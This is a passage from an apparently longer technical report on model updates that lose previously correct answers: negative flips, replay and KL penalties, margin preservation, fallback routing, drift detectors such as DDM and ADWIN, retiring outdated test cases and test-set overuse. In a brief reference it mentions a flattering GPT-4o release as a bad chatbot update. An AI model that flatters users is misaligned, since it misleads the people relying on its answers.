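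Zhang's experiment shows how the improvement given up to stay within a cap on lost correct answers can vary with the cap's size. A small classifier scored how likely each question was to be answerable, and when the score fell below a threshold, the system replaced the model's answer with "none of the above". A higher threshold catches more unanswerable questions but also discards more correct answers. The cap here is a share of all answerable questions, and Zhang chose the highest threshold that kept losses within it on a separate set of questions. Before Zhang added the classifier, the model declined 54.6% of the unanswerable questions.

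| Cap on lost answers | Correct answers lost, of 5,626 questions | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 61.9% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| None (default threshold) | 298 | 92.2% |

Allowing a handful of lost answers raised correct refusals by 12 points, and gaining another 18 points meant losing 290 more answers. A team that plots this curve can at least see how many correct refusals it would give up under a stricter cap on losses, although the curve differs for every kind of update.

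A cap that holds on the test cases may not hold in use. If new images resemble those used to set the threshold, the chance that a new image brings any loss under the zero cap is at most 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of groups of images used. This experiment used 183 groups, so the bound is about half a percent. The nonzero cap has no such guarantee.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

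Training algorithms adjust a model's weights in small steps, but the number of flips does not change smoothly with the weights. Developers therefore replace the cap on flips with a penalty that changes smoothly, and check the flip rate after training.

When a model trains only on new cases, it is not penalised for changing its old answers. Rehearsal, also called replay, adds this penalty by mixing a sample of old data into the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, greatly reduced forgetting. Developers can train the model to predict the replayed text again, or they can penalise it when its predictions on that text move away from those of the old version. The second method prevented more forgetting.

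The usual measure of how far predictions have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the old model gives to output y and q(y) is the probability that the new one gives it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge.

Developers who fine-tune somebody else's model often lack its original training data, but an approximation can be enough. *Forgetting in Language Models* points out that a language model can generate text similar to what it trained on. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined approximate replay with a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the model forgot virtually nothing but learned the new task slightly less well. With a weight of 0.001,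 it learned the task as well as under ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average.

**Positive-congruent training.** Rehearsal protects old behaviour in general, including the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed a more selective penalty in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). In its best-known form, the loss for the new model is

ordinary loss + λ · Σᵢ [α + β · 1(old model right on case i)] · dᵢ,

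where dᵢ is the distance between the two models' outputs on training case i, and 1(…) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. As *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains, α makes the new model imitate the old one everywhere, and β adds weight to the cases the old one got right. With α at 1 and β at 5, a departure from a correct old answer costs six times as much as an equal departure from a wrong one.

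*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that gain new categories. A classifier scores each category and picks the one with the highest score. Its margin on an image is the right category's score minus the highest score among the other categories. Adding categories shrinks these margins, so the updated model may mistake a cat for a dog in an image that the old model classified correctly.

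Their method adds a bonus to the scores of all new categories during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the bonus is 1.5, and an image of a cat scores 5 for "cat", an old category, and 4 for "dog", a new one. With the bonus, "dog" leads by 5.5 to 5, so training keeps raising the "cat" score relative to the "dog" score until "cat" wins despite the bonus. Once the bonus is removed, the old category has a wider margin than it would have had without it. Accuracy on the new categories suffers, because the bonus lets them win in training without much evidence. To offset this, the method also trains the model to imitate the old version and an independent model trained normally on all categories, in both cases only where they are right.

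On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Ricci and colleagues trained an old model on 500 categories and new models of the same design on all 1,000. They compared their method with positive-congruent training and with ELODI, which makes one model imitate a group of eight new models and the old one. The first column below uses all test images from the old categories as its denominator. The other two columns are calculated from the paper's error rates.

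| Method | Old categories: correct answers lost | Old categories: errors repaired | New categories: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 9.2% | 6.3% | 37.4% |
| Positive-congruent training, KL distance | 8.1% | 5.9% | 37.7% |
| Positive-congruent training, score distance | 7.6% | 5.1% | 41.4% |
| ELODI | 7.6% | 5.9% | 37.0% |
| Margin preservation, KL distance | 6.1% | 7.0% | 40.8% |
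| Margin preservation, score distance | 6.0% | 6.1% | 42.8% |

Margin preservation is designed to keep a new model from making errors on inputs the old model got right. In a demanding test that trained every new model from scratch, it cut these errors by a third, from 12.3% to about 8% of the answers the old model got right. In another test, which retrained only the last layer of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, it cut them by more than half, from 7.1% to 3.3% of test images.

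**Weight interpolation.** Schumann and colleagues leave the training of the new model alone and change its weights afterwards. A team trains the new version as usual, then takes a weighted average of each weight in the two versions:

θ = (1 − w) · θ(old) + w · θ(new).

Setting w = 0 gives the old model, and w = 1 gives the new one. The team tries several values in between and keeps one that has few negative flips and most of the new accuracy. In classification experiments, the method reduced negative flips without giving up the new model's gain in accuracy. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than either version alone. But both versions must have the same architecture, so the method can't be used when switching to a different provider or a larger model.

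Another approach, MUSCLE, trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make a new language model more compatible with the previous version.

### Keeping the old version in service

A team that cannot retrain a model can still send some requests to the old version. In selective fallback, the system estimates the risk of a negative flip for each request and routes the riskiest requests to the old version. This works only if the estimates are good, because each request sent to the old version may lose an improvement from the new one.

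Sheng and Lu tested several signals that a system could compute without knowing the right answer. One was the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own output. Others compared the model versions, such as how much less likely the old answer had become. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. Comparing versions often added useful information on code and harder mathematics, but no signal was best for every task or every pair of models.

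Their tentative explanation is that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single choice, so the model's confidence in that choice captures most of what matters. A program can be fluent and highly probable throughout but still fail because of one wrong line. Combining the signals rarely helped, and some of the code results are based on fewer than 20 flips.

The signals would also work less well in use than in the laboratory. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence ranked a random flip as riskier than a random preserved answer 82% to 85% of the time, but that test included only questions the old model had got right. Those questions are not identified in a live system, and across all questions the figure dropped to between 59% and 63%, where chance is 50%. Low confidence often marked a question that both versions got wrong.

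Routing a tenth of requests to the old model repaired five of 17 flips for one pair of models, raising accuracy by 1.8 points on a small set of coding tasks. A second pair had no net change in accuracy on another set of coding tasks. A third lost 0.3 points on grade-school mathematics because the improvements it gave up outnumbered the flips it repaired. Sheng and Lu picked the signal for each pair after seeing the results, so a real system might do worse.

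Search systems can keep the old version's contribution without estimating risk by merging the old and new lists of results. Irankhah and Arif gave each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each list, added the two scores and kept the top ten passages. On Natural Questions, merging E5 with BM25 cut broken queries from 63 to 12, but it also cut the net gain over BM25 from 1,359 queries to 997. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, the same merge cut broken queries and raised the net gain. A system that keeps both lists in full loses nothing that BM25 found, but it may have to pass twice as many passages to the language model.

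### What predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a way to predict during training how much a model will forget, which could save teams a lot of testing. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. At the same level of success on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on inputs from the new task, so a team could measure this divergence without any old data.

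Their clearest test used a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could solve the task in many ways, some much closer to its old behaviour than others. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for curves based on how far the weights had moved. In language models with 3 billion parameters, a KL curve accounted for 71%.

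Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the distance deliberately, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In the digit task, they identified the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from using answers close to the model's existing predictions, and supervised fine-tuning can share it if the example answers are similarly close.

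A small calculation shows why training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to its old behaviour. Suppose a model answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and both A and B are correct. If it learns from its own correct answers, it stops giving C and keeps A and B in their old ratio of five to two. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If it learns instead from a teacher's examples that contain only B, it stops giving A as well, and the divergence is log(1/0.2), or about 1.61, even though the model ends up always correct in both cases.

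Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own data. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning left the balance of learning and forgetting about the same, except for one family of models on one task. This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, whose models also stayed close to their starting point without a penalty. Adding a penalty to reinforcement learning may therefore protect old behaviour less than a team expects. For supervised fine-tuning, answers generated once by the initial model were not enough, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

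Later results on whether KL divergence predicts forgetting are mixed. *GFT* (2026) found that KL divergence and forgetting ranked training methods in the same order, but then used KL divergence as a stand-in for forgetting, so it adds only a little support. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL divergence tracked forgetting under a method that tries random changes to the weights and keeps what works, but found no association under reinforcement learning. This may be because the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot so little that there was hardly anything to predict.

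*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) is a more direct challenge, based on teaching two language models new facts by several methods. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, as expected, but on another, BioASQ, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so it has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The results cast doubt on a general rule that more divergence means more forgetting, but they do not establish that more divergence means less.

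There is also reason to expect exceptions, because KL divergence measures how much a model's probabilities change, not whether the change does harm. If a question has two possible answers and the model's probability for the right one falls from 55% to 45%, its preferred answer becomes wrong, but the divergence is only 0.02. If that probability instead rises from 90% to 99%, the model becomes more reliably right, and the divergence is 0.14. Such differences may average out over thousands of cases, so KL can still be a good guide for comparing several runs of the same kind of training, but it cannot replace running the old cases before release.

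### What protection costs, and how supporters reply

A model that imitates its predecessor can inherit its mistakes. This happened on a modest scale on ImageNet, where positive-congruent training reduced the losses but repaired fewer old errors than ordinary retraining (5.1% or 5.9% of images, against 6.3%). Zhang's method can only withdraw answers, so it never corrects a wrong one. In a second test on new images, it lost no answers and fixed none under either cap, while a rival method lost seven and fixed 13.

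Supporters reply that the cap applies only to correct answers, and that the problem comes from penalties that protect every old answer. A team can set α to zero so that the new model has no reason to copy an old error. Margin preservation with KL distance repaired old errors on 7.0% of images, more than ordinary retraining did, so protection and repair don't have to conflict. But this reply depends on knowing which old answers are right. If the answer key is out of date, the cap protects answers that have become wrong.

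Slower learning is harder to avoid. The same margin-preserving model misclassified 40.8% of images from new categories, compared with 37.4% after ordinary retraining. Its overall error rate was almost unchanged, so in effect it gave up accuracy on new categories to gain accuracy on old ones. Whether that helps depends on how often users need each. The lighter replay penalty did not make the model worse on new categories. This suggests that some old behaviour can be protected with little or no harm to new learning, and that the tradeoff begins when a team tries to prevent the last few losses of old behaviour.

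A strict cap could also block large improvements. Gemma 2 was 14.2 points more accurate than Gemma 1.1 on MMLU-Pro but lost 24.7% of the older model's correct answers, many of which may have been lucky guesses. Under a 5% cap, a team would have had to keep the weaker model. Supporters can answer that a team should apply the cap only to tasks that people depend on and the old model did reliably, and judge the rest by the average. The team could also offer both versions for a time, so that people who built on the old one can switch when they are ready.

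Protecting old behaviour also takes extra computing resources. Distillation requires the old model's outputs on the training data, margin preservation requires an extra model, and ELODI requires eight. Fallback keeps two versions in service. Customers who reach a model only through a provider's interface cannot use most of these methods, because they control neither the training nor the weights. They also lack access to the internal data behind many of the risk signals that Sheng and Lu tested. They can still compare the versions on their own cases, adjust the prompt, and stay on the old model for as long as the provider offers it.

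A customer who refuses every update that breaks something also misses everything those updates fix. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3 as a relevance grader with the direct prompt, 6.7% of grades went from right to wrong, but Yu and colleagues found that going back to Llama 3 would turn 21.8% of grades from right to wrong.

Finally, capping the loss from each update does not cap the total loss. If each version may lose 2% of what its predecessor got right, and the losses fall on different cases each time, about 18% of the original successes could be gone after ten updates, even though every release stayed within its limit. A regression suite built from cases the earliest versions got right would help expose this gradual loss.

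## The case for following the present and retiring old cases

Test cases that the earliest versions of a model got right can reveal a gradual decline in performance only while the expected answers are still correct. Where facts, rules and habits change, some researchers and engineers would train and test a model mainly on recent cases and retire older ones. They argue that a test is worth keeping only if a model that passes it serves today's users better.

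Outdated answers can build up quickly. Suppose a team adds the same number of test cases every month, and each month 2% of the answers that were still right go out of date. After two years, 37% of the oldest cases have a wrong answer, and so do 20% of all cases. A version that answers every question correctly by today's facts would score about 80%, and a release gate set at 95% would reject it. The developers could get it through only by teaching it some of the old answers again.

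The online shop that cut its return period from 30 days to 14 can avoid this by correcting the affected cases, because it knows which rule changed and when. Often nobody announces the change, as when fraudsters switch tactics or hospitals start recording the same illness differently. A team that cannot review every answer may then use a case's age as a rough guide to whether its answer is still correct.

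### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Most research on this problem concerns data streams, in which cases arrive one after another and the model must adapt to them. Gama, Žliobaitė and Bifet surveyed the methods in 2014. Researchers classify drift by how it unfolds over time.

In sudden drift, the right answer changes at a single point, as when the shop's new return rule takes effect. Every earlier case about the return period goes out of date on the same day, and the team can discard or correct them all. In gradual drift, the old and new answers are both in use for a while. If the shop introduces the 14-day rule one country at a time, last year's cases remain right for a shrinking share of customers. Some authors distinguish incremental drift, in which the answer changes in small steps, like a delivery charge that goes up every month.

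In recurring drift, an earlier state of the world comes back. If the shop allows 60 days for returns every December, a team that keeps only the latest three months of cases will have discarded last December's cases by the time it needs them again. Keeping only recent cases therefore suits sudden drift but works poorly for recurring drift, and a team may not know in advance which kind it faces.

### Testing on each case before training on it

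The usual way to score a model on a stream is prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train. The model makes a prediction for each new case, the system scores the prediction when the correct answer arrives, and only then can the model train on the case. The test set stays current because each case is used as a test once, before the model has trained on it.

The right answers often arrive late. A lender learns whether a borrower has defaulted only months or years after granting the loan. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) delayed each answer by 800 cases in their experiments for *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, so even the newest score measured the model's performance 800 cases earlier. Prequential scores also make it hard to compare versions, because versions used in different months are scored on different cases, and one month's cases may be easier.

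A prequential score needs some way to forget, because an average over the model's whole history hardly moves when something changes. One option is a sliding window, which averages only the latest cases. Another is a fading factor, a number a slightly below one that shrinks the weight of every earlier case each time a new one arrives:

error rate = S / N, where S = e + a · (previous S) and N = 1 + a · (previous N).

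Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. After 200 more cases, the average over the whole history is only 5.3%. An average over just the last 200 cases is 20%, and an average with a fading factor of 0.99, which gives each case 99% of the weight of the next one, is 18%. In Gama's drift experiments, change detection was fast only with a window or a fading factor. Fading factors took less computation than windows and did not require the system to store old cases.

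Discarding too many old cases makes the score noisy. A team might grade 100 cases a month for a model that is right about 90% of the time and losing one percentage point of accuracy a month. The latest month alone gives an up-to-date estimate with a standard error of 3 points. Averaging twelve months cuts the standard error to 0.9 points, but the estimate is 5.5 points too high because most of the cases come from when the model was better. Averaging three months gives the smallest typical error, with an estimate that is one point too high and a standard error of 1.7 points. The best averaging window gets shorter as drift speeds up and longer as graded cases become scarcer.

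### Two drift detectors

A drift detector raises an alarm when a stream of scores changes by more than chance would explain. Two of the best known are DDM, which compares the error rate with its past minimum, and ADWIN, which compares older results with newer ones.

**DDM.** The Drift Detection Method tracks the error rate p over all i cases since the current model started work, along with its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). If nothing changes, p + s should fall or level off as cases accumulate. DDM remembers the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, and applies two limits:

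warning: p + s ≥ p(min) + 2 · s(min)

drift: p + s ≥ p(min) + 3 · s(min).

At the warning, the system starts saving new cases. If the error rate then reaches the drift limit, the system trains a new model on only the saved cases and starts counting again from zero.

Suppose a model has made 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Its error rate p is 10% and the standard deviation s of that rate is 0.95 points, so the warning limit (p + 2s) is 11.90% and the drift limit (p + 3s) is 12.85%. If the true error rate now jumps to 30%, p + s will typically reach the warning limit after about 50 more cases and the drift limit after about 105. The new model has only the 55 or so cases between the two limits to learn from.

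Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results that grows while the results are stable and shrinks after a change. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes the procedure. ADWIN adds each new result to the window and checks every split of the window into an older and a newer part, provided both are large enough. If the two parts differ too much in at least one split, it drops the oldest result and repeats the check until no split differs too much. To save memory, it groups results into buckets and stores only each bucket's sum and variance.

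In the simplest form of the test, a difference in error rates is too large if it exceeds

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the older and newer parts and n is their total. The user chooses δ, which limits the chance that ADWIN will shrink the window at a given step when nothing has changed. The table applies both detectors to the same jump from 10% to 30%, with δ at 0.05 and the newer part starting at the change.

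| Cases since the change | DDM: p + s | ADWIN: gap needed, in points (actual gap 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.92%, warning | 34.5 |
| 105 | 12.87%, drift | 24.5 |
| 170 | New model already in use | 19.8, window shrinks |

DDM is quicker here, but it slows down after a long stable period because its average includes every earlier case. If the jump came after 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, DDM would need about 310 new cases to detect drift. ADWIN would need about 173, hardly more than before. ADWIN also does not drop all the old results at once. In the table's example, about 200 of the original 1,000 would still be in the window after 400 new cases.

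Both methods need correct answers for live cases, and both can miss a change that leaves the overall error rate the same. For example, if a fraud detector starts to miss more fraud but raises fewer false alarms, the two changes can cancel out. An alarm from either method can prompt a review of the test set, but reviewers still have to find which old cases are out of date.

### How quickly deployed models age

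Later medical studies cite *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) as evidence that models decline within years of deployment. More recently, researchers have measured the decline in several fields and tested ways to slow it.

*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a language model trained on news up to January 2012 with a copy updated every month. On later news, the model that wasn't updated had 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

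They then asked whether a team could prepare a model for the future using only past data. Their six tasks included summarising news, sorting academic papers and classifying land use from satellite images. One approach averaged the weights of past versions. Another multiplied the latest weights by a number slightly below one, to make the model less confident. A third assumed that the weights would keep moving in the same direction:

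θ(future) = θ(now) + α · (θ(now) − θ(previous)).

No method consistently beat using the latest version. Shrinking the weights helped with predicting and summarising news but did poorly on the other four datasets. Extrapolation usually made results worse. Even when the researchers used future data to choose α, the best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means moving the weights back toward the previous version would have worked better than moving them forward.

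This supports the advice to keep updating, at least for models of up to 770 million parameters, which are small by current standards. It is weaker evidence for discarding old data. Each month's version started from the previous month's weights, so the latest version had already trained on data from all the earlier months. When the researchers instead started from the same pretrained model every month, the models performed worse on future data.

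Models can deteriorate especially fast when somebody is trying to defeat them. Some malware generates thousands of domain names by algorithm so that infected computers can find their operators' servers, and security companies use models to recognise these names. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected malicious and harmless domain names from 2017 to 2025. They trained three existing detectors on 3 million names from a single year and tested them on every later year. Detectors trained on recent names started with low error rates but deteriorated within a year or two.

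Lee and colleagues then built a detector meant to last longer. They first trained it on the general structure of domain names, by having it fill in missing characters and recognise scrambled names, and then trained it to tell malicious names from harmless ones. With training data from 2017–2019, it missed 4.0% of malicious names in 2020 and 6.7% in 2025. A detector design from 2016, trained on the same data, missed 7.0% and 10.6%. False alarms also rose, from 3.3% to 9.7% for the new detector and from 2.3% to 7.1% for the older one.

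The new detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.0% in 2023 to 8.8% in 2024, and changes in the data may account for part of this rise. One of the two sources of harmless names had closed in 2022, and the collection gained only 1.9 million entries for 2024, compared with 15.6 million for 2022. The harmless names from 2024 may therefore be a different kind of sample as well as a newer one.

Much of what Lee and colleagues call concept drift is covariate shift. A name that malware generated in 2018 is still malicious, but different names turn up now. Old cases of this kind have become less relevant but are still correct, so a model that passes them has not learned anything false.

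### The price of learning only from recent data

Patient records give the clearest evidence that recent data can be too little. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with a mental health diagnosis would attempt suicide within a year. They trained models on records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, and tested them there and at Duke University's hospitals. The records covered a switch in diagnosis coding systems and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so both the inputs and their links to suicide risk could change.

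For each year from 2010 to 2020, the researchers trained one model on that year alone, another on all years up to then, and others that combined the years in more elaborate ways. Their own method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each year and uses weighted mixtures of these models as guesses about the future. It discards mixtures that do badly on a held-out sample of current patients, then chooses the model with the best worst-case result across the rest. A more cautious rival, maximin, optimizes for the worst case across all mixtures of the past years, including those that no longer fit current patients.

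The table gives the average AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who attempted suicide than to a random patient who did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data or method | Same year, Boston | Same year, Duke | Trained on earlier years, tested on Boston 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
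| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 |

The model trained only on the latest year performed worse than the pooled model, even on patients from that same year. Suicide attempts are rare, so a single year contains few examples, and the benefit of having more data outweighed the harm of including older data.

It also aged badly. Xiong and colleagues measured ageing as the share of a fresh model's advantage over guessing that an older model has lost:

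(AUC of fresh model − AUC of older model) / (AUC of fresh model − 0.5).

At Duke, the models trained on a single year lost 11.5% of this advantage after two years, the largest short-term loss of any method, while ADAPT lost 2.6%. A single-year model that scored 0.80 when new would score about 0.77 two years later. Over eight years in Boston, single-year training lost more than 17%, pooling lost 12.1% and ADAPT lost 7.7%. This is temporal overfitting, because the single-year models had fitted peculiarities of one year that did not last.

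Recent data still mattered a lot. A pooled model trained on data up to 2019 scored 0.888 on patients from 2020, while one trained only on data up to 2015 scored 0.824. Old records helped when added to new ones but were a poor substitute for them. Maximin, which gives past data too much weight, lost accuracy slowly but was the least accurate method from the start.

ADAPT's advantage depends on the future resembling some mixture of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event would need other measures. The comparison also used fairly simple statistical models, and a large pretrained model may need fewer recent examples because pretraining already gives it more information about the task.

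The domain-name study gave more support to recency. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of updating a detector each year. One trained a new model from scratch on all the data since 2017, and the other trained the previous version for one pass through the newest year's data. Both slowed the decline, and the second generally did better. But each update helped only for a short time, so the team would have to keep labelling new names every year.

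Like the monthly news models, these detectors carried over weights trained on earlier years. Lee and colleagues also froze all but the final classification layers of their own detector during updates to prevent forgetting. They tested each updated detector only on the following year's names, so the results would not show whether it had forgotten an older malware family that had become inactive and might return.

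Recurring drift is the strongest reason to keep old data somewhere. In *Efficient Data Stream Classification via Probabilistic Adaptive Windows*, Bifet, Read and colleagues propose a window of mostly recent examples and some older ones, so that a model retains information about earlier states of the world. Rehearsing old data during training also helps language models retain earlier information. For the shop, a few dozen cases from each past December would take little storage and would be ready when the 60-day rule returned.

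These results are mainly about training data and do not apply directly to tests. Training averages over many records, so an outdated record can still improve a model if most of it is still true, but an outdated test marks a right answer as wrong every time. A team could therefore reasonably train on ten years of data and test only on the latest year.

### When to retrain, warn or roll back

Retraining is not always the right response to a drift alarm. There may be too few new cases to train on, or the apparent drift may come from a broken sensor, in which case retraining would fit the model to faulty data. Sadeghian and colleagues give rules for choosing among three responses.

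The system retrains only if a detector has flagged a change, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have known correct answers, and the model's accuracy has fallen by at least five points. If there are signs of trouble but one of these conditions isn't met, the system alerts the staff and keeps the current model.

A retrained model first handles one case in five, and then all cases while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is worse by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always giving the commonest answer, or if the inputs look corrupted. At the end of the second stage, it compares the two models on the cases that only one of them got right:

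z = (repairs − negative flips) / √(repairs + negative flips).

The new model replaces the old one only if z is at least 1. With 60 repairs and 48 negative flips, z is 1.15, so the new model stays in use. If there are only 55 repairs, z falls to 0.69 and the old model goes back into use.

Sadeghian and colleagues expected these rules to do at least as well as simpler policies everywhere. They tested the rules on 13 streams, eight real and five with artificial changes added. The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each retraining, alert and rollback. The table gives the average score on four of the real streams when one retraining lowers the score as much as one wrong prediction.

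| Stream | Never retrain | Retrain every 2,700 cases | Retrain at each ADWIN alarm | Three responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect sensors, sudden changes | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 |
| Insect sensors, recurring changes | 78,499 | 245,533 | 219,997 | 200,903 |
| Forest cover, slow mixed changes | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 | 372,416 |
| Poker hands, hardly any change | 513,697 | 513,318 | 513,697 | 513,697 |

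With this penalty for retraining, one of the two simple retraining policies had the top score on every stream, although doing nothing scored just as well on the poker hands. The three-response rules beat the simple retraining policies and doing nothing on only four streams, and only when the penalty was high. On one of these streams, the penalty had to be between 41 and 1,013 errors per retraining, and on another it had to be between 237 and 961.

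Under the rules, waiting for answers, retraining and passing both trial stages took about 6,400 cases. On a stream of electricity prices, the detector found a change roughly every 1,700 cases, so the next change would usually arrive before the system had finished adapting to the last one. The trial stages also rejected many new models that would have helped. Removing these stages raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, though it also removed any chance of a rollback.

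Rollback did not protect the system from bad data either. In a test with subtly corrupted inputs, the system rolled back in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began, yet it scored about 25,800 points lower than a policy that retrained at every alarm. The rules did avoid unnecessary retraining. On a stream with one artificial change, the system retrained 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times for the policy that retrained at every alarm. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the underlying stream also had real drift.

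These results favour frequent updates when retraining takes few resources and all errors matter equally. Supporters of protecting old behaviour would reject the second condition, since a newly broken answer lowers the score no more than an old error that nobody fixed. The streams were also tables of numbers and categories. A bad chatbot update, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, can do harm that is hard to measure by counting wrong predictions, which would make a trial stage more valuable.

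No single setting worked on every stream. Lengthening the training window from 2,700 to 4,000 cases raised the average score by 3,120 on one group of streams and lowered it by 43,507 on two insect streams. Sadeghian and colleagues advise teams to test the settings on their own data. They retrained only on recent cases, so their results do not show whether older cases would have helped when a change recurred.

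Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied how much retraining a lender could skip, using 1.35 million loans to predict defaults in each year from 2010 to 2018. A model that they never updated had an average AUC of 0.608, and retraining every year on the previous three years raised it to 0.661. A selective policy achieved about three fifths of that gain, reaching 0.641, with two recalibrations and one retraining instead of nine. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers. They chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored it, so it would probably do less well on new loans.

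### Retiring test cases without hiding failures

A team that retires cases needs a rule that does not depend on which ones the new version fails. Suppose 40 old cases have outdated answers. The new version gives the current answer to 30 of them, which is marked wrong, and the outdated answer to the other ten, which is marked right. If the team reviews only the failures, it will remove the 30 but keep counting the ten as passes. It would also be tempted to blame drift for failures that are the model's fault.

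It is safer to record what each answer depends on, such as a policy page or a price list, and to review every linked case when that source changes. Cases without such a source can have expiry dates instead. A table of each model version's scores on each period's cases can help show whether a falling score reflects a change in the model or in the world, but somebody still has to check the answers.

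Retired cases can go into a dated archive, where they no longer affect releases. The team can bring back the December cases each winter, or test a new version on an old malware family when it reappears. If a case's answer is still right but its topic has become rare, the case could stay in the regression suite with little weight in the overall score, since a few customers may still ask about that topic.

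## The case for limiting what developers learn from the test set

Replacing outdated cases keeps a test set current, but a test set also becomes less reliable with use. Whenever developers see a result, they learn something about the test cases, and their next version may fit those cases better without serving users any better. Some statisticians and computer scientists would therefore hide the cases from developers, report as little as possible about each version, and collect new cases once developers have used the old ones to make a certain number of decisions.

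The theory comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies how statistical guarantees change when people choose each question about a dataset based on earlier answers. Its main lesson for repeated model updates is that the amount of overfitting to the test set depends on how much information about it reaches the developers. A team can reuse the same test cases many times if each result reveals very little about them.

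### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose a model would pass a share p of all requests, and a team tests it on n requests drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test score misses p by more than ε:

P(|score − p| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the chances for each model, or 2k · exp(−2nε²). Statisticians call this the union bound. With 1,000 cases and 400 models, the chance that any score is off by more than 7 points is at most 5%.

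The bound holds only if the team fixes the models before it sees any results. For example, a developer could test 399 models that answer at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but its score typically differs from that by a little over one percentage point. The developer keeps every model that scored above 50%, reverses all the answers of those that scored below, and builds a 400th model that gives the majority answer of these 399. After the reversals, each of the 399 is right on about 51.3% of the test questions. The 400th is right on about 69% of them, but on only half of new questions.

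The last score is 19 points too high, although the union bound was only 7 points. The developer built the 400th model from the test results, so different test questions would have produced a different model. For k models chosen in advance, the error is on the order of √(log k / n), but with a strategy like the majority vote it can reach √(k / n), which grows much faster with k (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*).

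Few developers would submit random models on purpose, but a team does something similar when it tries many small prompt edits, keeps each one that raises the score by a point and combines them.

### Revealing less about each version

Adding random noise to every score weakens this strategy, because the developer needs to know which models were lucky by a point or so. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer will often keep an unlucky model by mistake, and the majority vote will score only about 56%. Noise of that size would also hide a real gain of two or three points.

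The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses noise more sparingly. In its best-known form, it compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score; otherwise, the developer sees the test score with noise added. Mania and colleagues note that, in the worst case, noise lets a test set support quadratically more models than exact scores do. Ignoring constants, a set that could support 20 models could then support 400. Feng, Pennello and colleagues object in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) that such methods need either very large test sets or very heavy noise, which makes them impractical in much of medicine.

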